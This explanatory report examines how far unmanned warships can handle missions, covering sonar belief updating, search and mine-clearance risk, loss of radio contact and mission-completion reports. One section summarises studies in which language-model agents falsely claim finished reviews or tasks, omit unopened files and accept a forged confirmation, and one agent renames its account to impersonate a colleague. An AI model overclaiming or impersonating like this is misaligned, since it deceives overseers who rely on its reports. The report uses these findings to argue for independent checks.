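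The submarine's captain can also make the classifier's figures wrong. If he runs so quietly that it reports his submarine only 10% of the time, the same rate as for everything else, the reports carry no information and the belief should stay at 10%. Software that still assumes an 80% detection rate would raise the belief to 47% on a false alarm. After a single look without a report, it would lower the belief to 2%, and the ship would move on.

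The commander's intent has to be written into the reward function. Suppose a firm track of a submarine earns 10 points, being detected loses 6, and the ship can get a firm track only by sending a sonar pulse that reveals its own position. If the ship believes there is a 47% chance that a submarine is there, the pulse has an expected value of 4.7 − 6, or −1.3, so the ship should keep listening. At 88%, the value is +2.8 and it should send the pulse. If being detected loses 9 points, it should keep quiet even at 88%. The ship's decision depends on these point values, but the admiral's order doesn't include them.

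Computers cannot in practice find the exact best plan for any realistic patrol, because the best action can depend on everything the ship has done and sensed so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With five actions and four possible readings each hour, there are 20 combinations an hour and 20²⁴⁰ possible histories over 240 hours, a number with 313 digits. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) recount in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that finding the best policy is "PSPACE-hard". This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and no efficient method is known.

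Golowich and colleagues also proved that informative sensors make the problem much easier. They measure informativeness by a number γ. The sensor readings predicted from any two beliefs must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. The running time of their algorithm has 1/γ⁴ in an exponent, so halving γ multiplies that exponent by 16. Radar readings of a ferry correspond to a fairly high γ, but a submarine captain tries to push γ towards zero by making the submarine hard to detect.

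Engineers settle for approximate solutions, which consider only a sample of the beliefs the ship might plausibly reach. Kurniawati credits the breakthrough to one such method, which found a good policy for a target-chasing problem with 870 states in about 50 hours. Earlier programs took hours on problems with fewer than 30 states. Later methods handle far larger problems and have made POMDPs practical for many robots. Even so, a strait 20 by 40 nautical miles, divided into one-mile squares, gives 640,000 combinations of ship and submarine positions, without counting fuel, heading or whether the submarine has heard the ship.

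Some researchers avoid the difficulty by assuming that the software knows the state, as *DHEA-MECD* (2026) does for an underwater vehicle tracking several targets. That is reasonable once the vehicle has found the targets, but it leaves out the search, which takes up most of the ten-day patrol. Faster solvers also can't supply the missing model of the submarine's captain, and an approximate policy is only as good as the probabilities and rewards that people put into it.

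### How errors compound

A mission is also a chain of steps that depend on one another. The ship can't follow a submarine it has misclassified, or report the course of one it has lost. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 20-step mission succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step mission 61%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states that this formula assumes every step is equally reliable, errors are independent, and nothing corrects an error, so a single error fails the task. Solving the formula for the number of steps shows that a system can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps with a chosen success rate s. With 99% reliability per step, the chance of success falls to about 50% after 69 steps, and with 99.9% it does so after 693. If a navy wants 90% of missions to succeed, a system with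 99% reliability per step can handle missions of only about 10 steps.

Recovery changes the result a great deal. If the ship notices and corrects a fraction r of its errors in time, the effective reliability of each step rises from p to p + r(1 − p). With p at 99%, the chance of completing the mission becomes:

| Errors corrected in time | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 61% | 37% |
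| Half | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 95% | 90% |

This explains much of navigation's success. A ship that made a new plan every second for nine days would make 777,600 plans. If each plan were 99% reliable and the ship could not recover from errors, it would probably make a fatal one within about 70 seconds. Ships arrive because they correct most of their mistakes at the next sensor reading. The patrol offers far fewer chances to correct mistakes, so its r is lower even if the software is equally good at each step.

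If the other assumptions are wrong, the chance of success could be lower or higher than 61%. If the error rate climbs steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the fiftieth, the chance is about 36%. If errors cluster, so that some missions go badly wrong and the rest go perfectly, more than 61% can succeed. Faults can also spread from ship to ship. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, described a US Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix the software.

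The best measurements of long chains of steps come from language models, the technology behind chatbots, which much recent research also uses to plan missions at sea. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a trivial job for which they supplied the plan and all the facts. Models that answered without first reasoning in writing made more errors as the task went on, partly because their earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. The best open model fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reasoned first didn't have this fault, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps. The length of a procedure alone is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt such software, although this test involved no hidden facts and no opponent.

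On messier tasks, results are less regular than the formula suggests. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not a law. In one test, models ran a simulated vending business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered.

Chen and colleagues also describe how software that runs for a long time has to summarise its records to save space, and how a summary can drop a restriction that hasn't come up lately. On a patrol, the instruction "avoid escalation" might go unused for a week and be missing when the foreign patrol boat appears. A sensible precaution would be to keep the captain's limits outside the summarised record and have a separate program check every plan against them. This would work better for limits on distance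 than for judgements about what looks threatening.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several language-model agents shared a task, and found that the agents seldom used the chance to recover. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, and its visible effect appeared after a further 67% of the run. On a ten-day patrol, those proportions would put the error on the second day and its visible effect about a week later.

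One agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often agents recover. They also used a language model for the classification, and the systems they studied are older than today's best. Still, going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same bad plan. A ship can undo even less, because it can't take back a sonar pulse that a submarine has already detected.

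### When the ship loses contact

A person on shore could catch some of these errors, as long as the ship has a radio link to shore. In war, an enemy will try to break that link by jamming, which means drowning out radio signals with noise. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute concluded from the war in Ukraine that drones at sea will have to carry out longer and more complicated tasks without a radio link.

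A ship on a secret patrol also cuts its own link. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, points out that any transmission can guide an enemy's weapons to the ship, so its AI has to run on board without outside connections. Babick is a retired naval officer who works for EdgeRunner, an onboard-AI company, and he was writing about crewed destroyers, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a ship with nobody aboard. A ship keeping radio silence can still receive new orders from the fleet, but it can't confirm that it received them or request clarification.

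Communication links can also fail without enemy interference. In August 2025, an outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen US Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report. In tests that April, Starlink had already struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles at once. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, considers the risk worth taking because the service is cheap and available everywhere. That is a fair argument for using Starlink, but it doesn't settle what the boats should do during the next outage.

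An unmanned vessel can also lose the ship that controls it, even while its radio still works. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reported that in October 2026 the US Navy sent an unmanned vessel out with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. If an enemy sinks the ship controlling such a vessel, another ship has to take over. The replacement needs the right codes, an up-to-date account of what the vessel has been doing, and the authority to command it. The vessel needs a way to tell the replacement from an enemy using captured codes. A navy can settle the order of succession before sailing, but a longer list of possible controllers gives an enemy more of them to imitate.

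When no message arrives, an unmanned ship may be unable to tell whether the fleet is keeping quiet, suffering interference or sunk, but its software still has to choose what to do.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The mission | The ship may act on orders that no longer apply, and nobody can stop it |
| Loiter (wait in a set area) | The chance to resume when contact returns | Fuel, time and the submarine's track; a waiting ship is easier to find and capture |
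| Return | The ship and its recordings | The mission; the route home may also lead an enemy to a base or supply ship |
| Disable (erase secrets, lock weapons, or sink the ship) | Codes, software and weapons | Part or all of the ship, even if the alarm was false |

A merchant ship can often slow down or stop in open water if something goes wrong, but a warship close to an enemy may have no safe fallback. If it turns back when it loses contact, an enemy can defeat a patrol with a jammer. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has spoken of having to cross 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. That takes about 15 days each way at 14 knots, so if a ship is set to turn back after 12 hours of silence, jamming it for that long on arrival would waste a month of sailing.

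Continuing avoids that but gives up control of the ship. If the two governments agree to a ceasefire on the sixth day, a ship that hasn't received the news may keep shadowing a submarine whose captain knows about the ceasefire. The risk is greater if the ship may use weapons without human approval, which is a question of authority as well as engineering. Sinking the ship protects its secrets but destroys a vessel that costs about $40 million, when the fault may be only a broken aerial.

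A navy would do better to choose different responses for different stages of the patrol than one for all of it. The ship might continue through 48 hours of planned silence, move to a quieter area if the next scheduled broadcast doesn't arrive, and go home only after several have failed. Its weapons could lock at the first missed broadcast while the sonar keeps listening. These rules need some variation, because an enemy who learns the timetable can jam broadcasts just long enough to trigger the response it wants. In its July 2025 notice, the US Navy asked for ships that continue their missions "safely" after losing contact, and on a patrol like this one, most of the difficulty is in doing so safely.

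### What researchers have tested

Most recent research on mission autonomy at sea uses a language model to turn an order into a plan. Earlier planners for unmanned boats and aircraft working together usually followed fixed rules and struggled over long periods, according to *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026). In *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025), Ud Din, Akram and colleagues used GPT-4 to write plans for a simulated two-metre boat inspecting four docking stations. The model could choose between two actions, moving to a position and taking a picture. If an action failed, the controller reported the reason and GPT-4 wrote a new plan.

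The three test missions were to inspect all four stations, inspect all four in a given order, and inspect two of them. The published results compare the planned and actual paths but give no success rate or comparison with an older planner. The system shows that ordinary language can replace hand-written waypoints, but the submarine patrol needs many more than two actions, and its failures come without a stated reason.

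Other systems add safeguards around the language model. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) has two language models check whether an underwater vehicle can carry out a mission before planning it. They compare the mission with a list of the vehicle's capabilities and judge it fully possible, partly possible or impossible. The system and the user then plan the mission together, and replan it if necessary. This is a practical way for the system to recognize when to ask for help, but it depends on a user who can answer. It also deals with missing equipment, which is much easier to list in advance than situations nobody foresaw.

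Language models also estimate physical effects poorly. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz and Carlucho, 2026) therefore uses a language model to choose actions and a second model, trained to predict how the vehicle moves, to calculate how long each action should last. The system also maps obstacles from satellite images, charts and forecasts. It identified navigable water with 96% accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure how often missions succeeded.

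*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) lets a language model propose a new speed, turning radius, route and return heading after a fault. Conventional software then forces the numbers into preset safe ranges and rejects any plan with a missing value. These checks protect the vehicle from absurd commands, but they can't detect when a sensible-looking route drops tasks the vehicle should have kept.

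Researchers have delegated much less in trials at sea. In a test off La Spezia, Italy, on 19 November 2025, software chose the depth at which cooperating underwater vehicles travelled. The vehicles were monitored throughout from an Italian Navy research ship and an inflatable boat (*Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, 2026). *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a language model to interpret orders for inspecting ships' hulls, but tested it in simulation, while the layer meant to manage the mission was still under development.

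In the American trial closest in length to the ten-day patrol, a T38 Devil Ray boat ran for eight days with no crew or escort, went about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position for a long period and returned, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). The report calls this a fully autonomous mission. The boat's endurance is impressive, but travelling and holding position are both navigation. In December 2025, two Watcher boats built for the Marine Corps went through government-led tests of autonomy and of performance in degraded conditions. Defense Daily's *HII, Metalcraft Complete Prototype Small USV Project For DIU, Marines Corps* reports the tests but gives no scores.

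ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026) describes how the US Navy uses its prototypes Sea Hunter and Seahawk in submarine hunting to extend the reach of crewed ships by sending them data. This requires a working data link.

Navigation may be ahead of mission autonomy partly because it received more funding. Calfee (2018) found in *The Navy Needs an Autonomy Project Office* that nearly two-thirds of the US Navy's research organisations working on unmanned systems were studying navigation control, often without coordinating. Mission autonomy and testing received the fewest resources, although Calfee, then a Navy captain, judged that they needed the most work. His figures are eight years old, and language models have since made planning much cheaper to research. More money would probably produce better planners and simulators, but realistic opponents to test them against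 would take longer to arrange, because they require submarine crews willing to spend weeks at sea trying to fool an unmanned ship.

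## How a ship can know and report that a mission is complete

A ship's position log shows whether it has arrived. An enemy can falsify satellite navigation, but the ship can check its position against the water depth and the coastline on radar. It is harder to confirm that an area has been searched, mines cleared or a target disabled. For example, no sensor measures the absence of a submarine, so the ship has to infer it from where it searched, how well its sonar could detect a submarine there and what it did not find.

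### Finishing the actions and achieving the purpose

An order to clear a channel of mines usually contains a list of actions, such as towing a sonar along twelve lines, and a purpose, such as making the channel safe for a supply ship. A ship can tow its sonar along every line and still leave a mine behind. Its log can prove that it finished the actions, but not that the channel is safe, because that depends on things the log doesn't record.

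Koopman was an American mathematician whose wartime work for the US Navy founded search theory. His 1956 paper, *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases*, divided any search into three parts: the movements of searcher and target, the sensor's performance on each pass, and the resulting overall chance of contact. A searching ship's position log records only the ship's own movements. The ship has to estimate its sensor's performance, and any error in that estimate carries over into the overall chance of contact it calculates.

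*Understanding Information Uncertainty within the Context of a Net-Centric Data Model* (Cramer, 2008) defines "percent clearance", a standard measure in mine clearance, as the average probability that a mine at any given point in the area has been removed. Planners can calculate it before the work starts, without knowing whether the area contains any mines. A ship's report of 80% clearance therefore describes how thorough its work was, given the assumed quality of its equipment, and doesn't mean that it found four out of five mines.

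### How much an empty search proves

Koopman's random-search formula gives the probability P that a searcher detects a target that is in the area:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

Here v is the searcher's speed, t is the time spent searching and A is the area. W is the sweep width, the width of the strip a perfect sensor would need to cover to make as many detections as the real one. A ship that often misses submarines has a small sweep width, even if it occasionally hears one from far away.

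The formula comes from dividing the search into short steps, as *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025) does for underwater robots. In each step of length Δt, the ship sweeps an area of WvΔt, so its chance of detecting the submarine is WvΔt/A. The chance that the submarine is still undetected shrinks by that fraction at every step, and over many tiny steps it becomes exp(−Wvt/A).

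Suppose a ship with a sweep width of 2 nautical miles searches 400 square nautical miles at 10 knots for 24 hours. It sweeps 480 square nautical miles, or 1.2 times the area. If its path is random, the probability P of detecting a target in the area is 1 − exp(−1.2), or 70%. P falls short of 100% because a random path covers some water twice and misses some altogether. A perfect sensor towed along neat parallel lines would cover the whole area in 20 hours. Real searches usually fall between these two cases.

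If intelligence staff gave a 50% chance beforehand that a submarine was in the area, the chance after an empty search is:

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5) = 0.23

After a full day of finding nothing, there is still a 23% chance that the submarine is there. Getting that down to 5% takes about 59 hours.

These numbers hold only if the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, stays inside it, and does not react to the ship. Each stretch of the search must be independent of the others, and the sweep width must be correct and constant. The ship must also recognise a submarine when it detects one.

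A submarine captain can break most of these assumptions. He can leave when he hears the ship and return after it has gone, so he may be in an area the ship has already searched. The way he moves also affects the chance of detecting him. Abd El-Fadeel's (1985) Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Mathematical Model for Calculating Non-Detection Probability of a Random Tour Target*, modelled a target that moves in straight legs and changes direction at random. Koopman's formula fitted well when the legs were long compared with the square root of the area (20 miles in this example). With much shorter legs, the result approached that for a target that moves like a diffusing particle.

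The sweep width is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. Brintzenhofe points out in *Deriving Effective Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals* that analysts typically compute it for continuous signals, although almost every type of target also emits intermittent ones. A submarine that is noisy for ten minutes a day is much harder to find than its average noise suggests. If the true sweep width in the example is 1 mile instead of 2, the ship will report a 5% chance that a submarine remains after 59 hours when the actual chance is 19%, and an empty search won't reveal the mistake.

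### Why "complete" needs a threshold

The chance that a submarine remains never reaches zero, so someone has to decide how low is low enough. The table shows how many hours the ship in the example would need for different thresholds and starting estimates.

| Acceptable chance that a submarine remains | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 28 | 55 |
| 10% | 0 | 44 | 72 |
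| 5% | 15 | 59 | 87 |
| 1% | 48 | 92 | 120 |

The right row depends on what will happen next. A commander about to send a troopship through might insist on 1%, while one who only wants to know where to send the next patrol might accept 20%. A commander should make this choice because it requires weighing lives and ships against days of searching. If software could set its own threshold, it could finish any search on time by raising the acceptable risk.

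The commander doesn't have to get the threshold right at the start. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), a paper on the hunt for the missing airliner MH370, describes another of Koopman's results. If a well-planned search for a stationary target finds nothing and more time becomes available, the searcher can update the probabilities and plan the extra time from there. The final chance of detection is the same as if the searcher had planned the longer search from the beginning. A commander can therefore order a 24-hour search, read the report, and order another 35 hours if 23% is too high.

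Sometimes the deadline determines how much remaining risk is acceptable when a mission is declared complete. *A new risk model for mine counter operations* (Craig, 2020) describes the 2003 clearance of the Khawr Abd Allah waterway, which had to open so that a British ship could deliver humanitarian supplies to Iraq. The clearance was estimated to take about four weeks, but only 24 hours were allowed, so whatever risk remained after a day had to count as acceptable. That can be a reasonable decision in a war, but it depended on the need for the supplies, which mine-hunting software could not have determined from sonar data.

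### How many mines are left

Navies have worked on this problem longest in mine clearance. In mine hunting, a sonar finds mines one at a time. Cramer calculates percent clearance for this method by multiplying six numbers: the proportion of mines that are detectable at all, the reliability of the hunting system, and the probabilities of classifying a mine as mine-like, identifying it, finding it again and destroying it. If all six are 95%, the clearance is 74%. Adding a sweep that sets off 60% of mines raises it to 89%, provided that the mines the sonar missed are no harder to sweep than the others.

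The number of mines found then gives an estimate of how many remain. Let p be the percent clearance and m the number found. If every possible number of mines was equally likely beforehand, the expected number remaining is (m + 1)(1 − p)/p. A ship that finds four mines at 80% clearance has probably left more behind than one that finds none at the same clearance, because finding four mines is evidence of a minefield.

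A commander cares mainly about the danger to the next ship. *Evaluation of mine threat* (Redmayne, 1996), a report for NATO's undersea research centre, gives a simple formula for it. With i mines in a channel of width C, the chance that the first ship through suffers serious damage is 1 − (1 − w/C)^i, where w is the width of the strip in which a mine would damage it. The table uses 50 metres for w and 500 metres for C, so each remaining mine has a 10% chance of damaging the ship.

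| Work done | Mines found | Expected mines left | Chance that at least one is left | Risk to the first ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (80% clearance) | 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 2.4% |
| One pass (80% clearance) | 4 | 1.25 | 67% | 11.6% |
| Two passes (96% clearance) | 4, all on the first pass | 0.21 | 18% | 2.1% |

With a threshold of 5%, the channel would be open after one pass in the first case and closed in the second, although the ship did the same thing in both. Another pass that found nothing would open the channel in the second case. Rosenthal describes real operations the same way in *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity*, with staff planning further clearances of the same area until the risk falls below the threshold.

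Rosenthal, a statistician at a US Navy research centre, objects to treating every number of mines as equally likely. In practice, that assumption gives about the same answers as expecting a quadrillion mines. He argues that mine-clearance staff nearly always have better information, such as how many mines the enemy owns. If the minelayer in the second case had room for only five mines, and every number up to five was equally likely, the expected number left would fall from 1.25 to 0.5. If its captured log shows that it laid ten, six are still there, and the 80% clearance figure was almost certainly wrong. A ship at sea may have neither fact, which is a good reason for people ashore to make the final estimate.

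Sending a ship through a channel is a poor test of whether it is clear of mines. Many mines have a ship count, a setting that lets a chosen number of ships pass before the mine explodes. An unmanned ship that passes unharmed could therefore have moved a mine one step closer to exploding under a later ship. Redmayne's simple formula assumes that every mine is ready to explode under the first ship, but much of his report deals with mines that aren't.

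### Judging damage after a strike

Commanders once judged damage by watching. Diehl and Sloan explain in *Battle Damage Assessment* that early battles covered a small enough area and ended soon enough for one person to see how they developed. A ship that fires at a target over the horizon has to rely instead on a drone's camera, a satellite pass or a change in the enemy's radio signals.

Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, lists three questions for a damage assessment: what physical damage the strike did, whether the target still works, and how the loss affects the enemy's wider system. A camera helps mostly with the first. If a coastal radar stops transmitting after a missile hits it, the missile may have destroyed it or its operators may have switched it off. Even if the radar is destroyed, a second one ten miles away may be sending data to the same missile battery.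 Assessments therefore change as more information arrives, and early claims of success are often overstated.

The assessment also determines whether to fire again. Jacobs and Gaver (1997), in *Probability models for battle damage assessment (simple shoot-look-shoot and beyond)*, modelled how imperfect assessments affect that decision. Suppose, for example, that a missile disables its target 70% of the time, and that the ship's assessment software reports "disabled" for 90% of disabled targets and, wrongly, for 20% of working ones. When it reports "disabled", the target is still working 9% of the time. When it reports "still working", the target is already disabled 23% of the time, and a second missile would be wasted. Requiring stronger evidence before the software reports "disabled" reduces the first error and increases the second, so the commander again has to say which matters more. An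 enemy can make the first error much more common by lighting a smoke fire on deck.

### When AI agents report on their own work

All of these calculations assume the ship accurately reports what it did. Recent tests of language-model agents give reason to doubt this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five sets of files to review, with tasks that included checking a billing service for security flaws and vetting mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for one that refused three tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files always fitted into the model's working memory, nobody sabotaged the tools, and the instructions asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

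The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. About 53% of incomplete runs ended with a false claim of a complete review, and about 27% with a report that didn't mention the unopened files. Overall, 55% of runs ended in a misleading report. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across models. In a follow-up experiment with six of the models, the more capable ones were no more honest about what they hadn't opened.

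The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while runs that opened every file missed 32%, so the false claims hid real failures. But the researchers built the tasks to be demanding and adjusted them while testing one company's model, and they warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

Agents can also finish a list of actions without achieving its purpose. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported that it was done. The person who had asked for the work still didn't have it. Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 69.3% overstated success.

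A closer parallel to a ship is a robot that has to judge the world through a camera. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated household robot on 1,000 tasks, such as finding a lamp and switching it on. The robot got no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each task with a report, which the researchers checked against the true state of the simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 24.6% of its runs with a false report, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 69.9% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Most false claims of success came when the robot had made no progress.

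Some models made the opposite mistake. One reached the goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of those it kept moving until time ran out, without reporting anything. A ship with this fault would keep searching an area long after meeting the commander's threshold. When the researchers told the robot whether its path was blocked or an object was out of reach, most models completed more tasks, but several barely improved at reporting that they had completed them.

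*CodeActionBench* (2026) reports better results for agents that controlled a robot arm using camera images, contact sensors and readings of the arm's own position. Between 88% and 98% of their claims of success were correct, depending on the agent. Contact sensors can detect whether the arm is holding a cup, which probably explains part of the difference. A ship listening for a submarine is more like the household robot.

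A second party who can check the result may help even more. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed conversations ended with the agent claiming success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the phone now worked, only 3% of failed conversations ended that way. Advani cautions that having only one such setting can't prove that the checking caused the difference. Because most conversations succeeded, false claims of success occurred in only about 6% of all conversations. A navy would therefore need to know both how often a system fails and how often it reports a failure as a success.

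Asking a second language model to review the record was a weak check. The best reviewer scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and confident closing language misled the reviewers. An outside party can also fool an agent. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent returning a purchase received a forged confirmation and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. An enemy decoy that gives off the signals of a sinking ship could fool an unmanned warship in the same way.

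The percentages from these tests don't apply to ship software. None of the tests took place at sea, and conventional programs, which don't write reports in this way, can do much of a ship's tracking and navigation. The same weakness is most likely to appear where a language model both plans the mission and describes the result, as in much of the recent research on mission planning. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, though they didn't test this. If so, a model trained the same way would have the same weakness on a ship. The researchers caught the false claims because they had the complete logs, but a fleet waiting for news from a patrol has only the report.

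A sensible precaution is to have a simple program, rather than the agent, write the factual part of the report. The program can use the position log to calculate which water the ship covered, and the sensor's fault record to check whether the sonar was working at the time. The agent can then add its interpretation, clearly labelled as such.

### What a usable report contains

A report that a commander can act on needs five parts. The table gives an example for a 24-hour search in which the ship did not search one corner of the area.

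| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What the ship did | 240 miles of search lines at 10 knots, with times |
| What it detected | Two faint contacts: one probably a fishing boat, one unresolved |
| Confidence | 73% chance of detecting a submarine in the water it searched, assuming a 2-mile sweep width |
| What it skipped | 30 square miles in the north-east corner, because of fishing nets |
| Evidence | Position log, sonar recordings, sensor fault records |

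The skipped corner is only 7.5% of the area, and leaving it out lowers the overall chance of detection from 70% to 67%. But if the ship never enters it, the chance that a submarine remains in the area can't fall below 7%, however long the ship searches elsewhere. With a threshold of 5%, the search can't be complete. A report that gave only the hours and the distance would not show this.

Confidence can also vary from place to place. According to *Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments* (2018), underwater vehicles hunting mines can estimate their chance of detecting a mine from the complexity of the seabed. Such a vehicle could report high confidence over flat sand and low confidence over rocks, and staff could then send a second vehicle only to the rocks.

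The ship should send the inputs to its calculation as well as the result. The 23% from the full search depends on the starting estimate of 50%, which the fleet may have revised since the ship sailed. If the fleet now thinks the starting chance was 80%, the same empty search leaves 55%. With the sweep width, speed, time and area, staff can redo the calculation, and they can correct the sweep width if another ship has found that the submarine is quieter than expected.

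These few numbers can also be sent over a weak link. At 100 bits per second, a 200-byte summary takes 16 seconds to send, while 10 megabytes of sonar images take more than nine days. Underwater vehicles routinely face such limits. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019) explains that in shallow water sound is their only way to send messages more than a few metres, and that acoustic links are slow, unreliable and subject to varying delays.

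So the evidence usually has to stay aboard until the ship returns or meets another vessel. Until then, the fleet can see the ship's conclusions but can't check them. The ship can at least include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the recordings, so that analysts can later confirm that nobody has altered them. The fingerprint can't show that the sonar was working properly. If there is room for only one more item, a short clip of the unresolved contact is probably the best choice, because an experienced sonar operator ashore may recognise it.

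A ship ordered to keep radio silence can't send even the 16-second summary. The commander can decide before the ship sails which findings justify breaking silence. A confirmed submarine might, but an empty search probably wouldn't. Silence could then mean that the ship found nothing, that it is still searching, or that it has sunk. Until a report arrives, the fleet has to treat the area as unsearched, even if the ship met its threshold days ago.

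## What unmanned vessels have done on real missions

If missions are harder to hand over than navigation, unmanned vessels should have succeeded mostly at short tasks or at tasks where people made the main decisions. There should be no example of a vessel pursuing several goals against an opponent for a long time without supervision. This is difficult to test because militaries readily publish their successes but rarely explain how much of the decision-making they left to the software.

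### Ukraine's attack boats

Ukraine had almost no navy left after Russia's invasion, so it turned to small boats packed with explosives. Parker describes them as remotely controlled and 5 to 8 metres long. Each boat's only task was to reach a Russian ship or harbour and explode there. People chose the target, and operators guided the boats from beyond the horizon, often in swarms meant to overwhelm the defences.

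The boats helped keep much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in port, which let Ukrainian grain ships sail along the coast to the Turkish Straits. According to The Aviationist (2026), Russia also moved a large part of the fleet away from Crimea and spent heavily on defences against the boats. Other weapons also contributed. Keating, in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, credits the combined use of sea drones and missiles, which threatened Russian ships and their escort helicopters at the same time.

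Ukraine has since fitted some of the boats with heat-seeking anti-aircraft missiles, and one boat brought down a helicopter, according to The Business Standard's *What is the sea drone that rescued US helicopter crew?* Livingstone's *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Ukraine was also launching flying drones from boats. A remote operator can use these new payloads without the boat's software having to process information about the purpose of the attack.

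It is unclear how many boats failed to arrive, or how much of the final approach was left to software when Russia jammed the link. The campaign is still strong evidence that cheap unmanned boats can change a war at sea, but it is weak evidence about mission autonomy, because an attack boat does not have to revise its plan over several days or report its own success.

### A missile launch and years of surveillance

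In September 2021 the US Defense Department released a video of Ranger, an unmanned ship converted from a commercial supply vessel, firing an SM-6 missile from a launcher on its deck. This was a test with one task and no opponent. The department did not say in its announcement who selected the target, who gave the command to fire, or whether anyone was aboard. The launch showed that an unmanned ship can carry and fire a large missile, which is mainly an engineering problem and separate from the problems of finding a target and deciding to attack it.

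Ranger later spent five months in the Indo-Pacific with three other medium vessels, Mariner, Sea Hunter and Seahawk. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific* that the Navy still uses all four to develop its programme. The deployment is good evidence that such ships can spend months far from home, though Stassis gives no figures for how often people went aboard or took control.

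The US Fifth Fleet, which operates around the Arabian Peninsula, set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain to work with unmanned craft and AI. Its area covers about 2.5 million square miles, and it has tried more than 23 unmanned systems (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The main task was to watch Iranian vessels and other passing ships. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who then commanded the fleet, argued in 2022 that cheap unmanned craft would let it use its crewed ships more efficiently, according to Forces News' *How a US Navy sea drone unit rescued Apache crew*. Under that plan, the craft keep watch and people decide which sightings call for a warship.

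The US Fourth Fleet copied the approach in the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico, using unmanned vessels to map smuggling routes. *How US Navy experiments could get drones beyond spying and into battle* (Eckstein, 2024) quotes the fleet's commander as saying that some stayed at sea for six to nine months. That is far longer than the ten-day submarine patrol, but the vessels had only one main job. At the same conference, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the Navy's drone programme, said the service needed to get "beyond surveillance".

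Neither fleet has published how many suspicious ships its craft missed. That number would be hard to obtain, because a smuggler who slips past the sensors leaves no trace. Months of patrols are therefore much better evidence of endurance than of good judgement.

### The rescue off Oman

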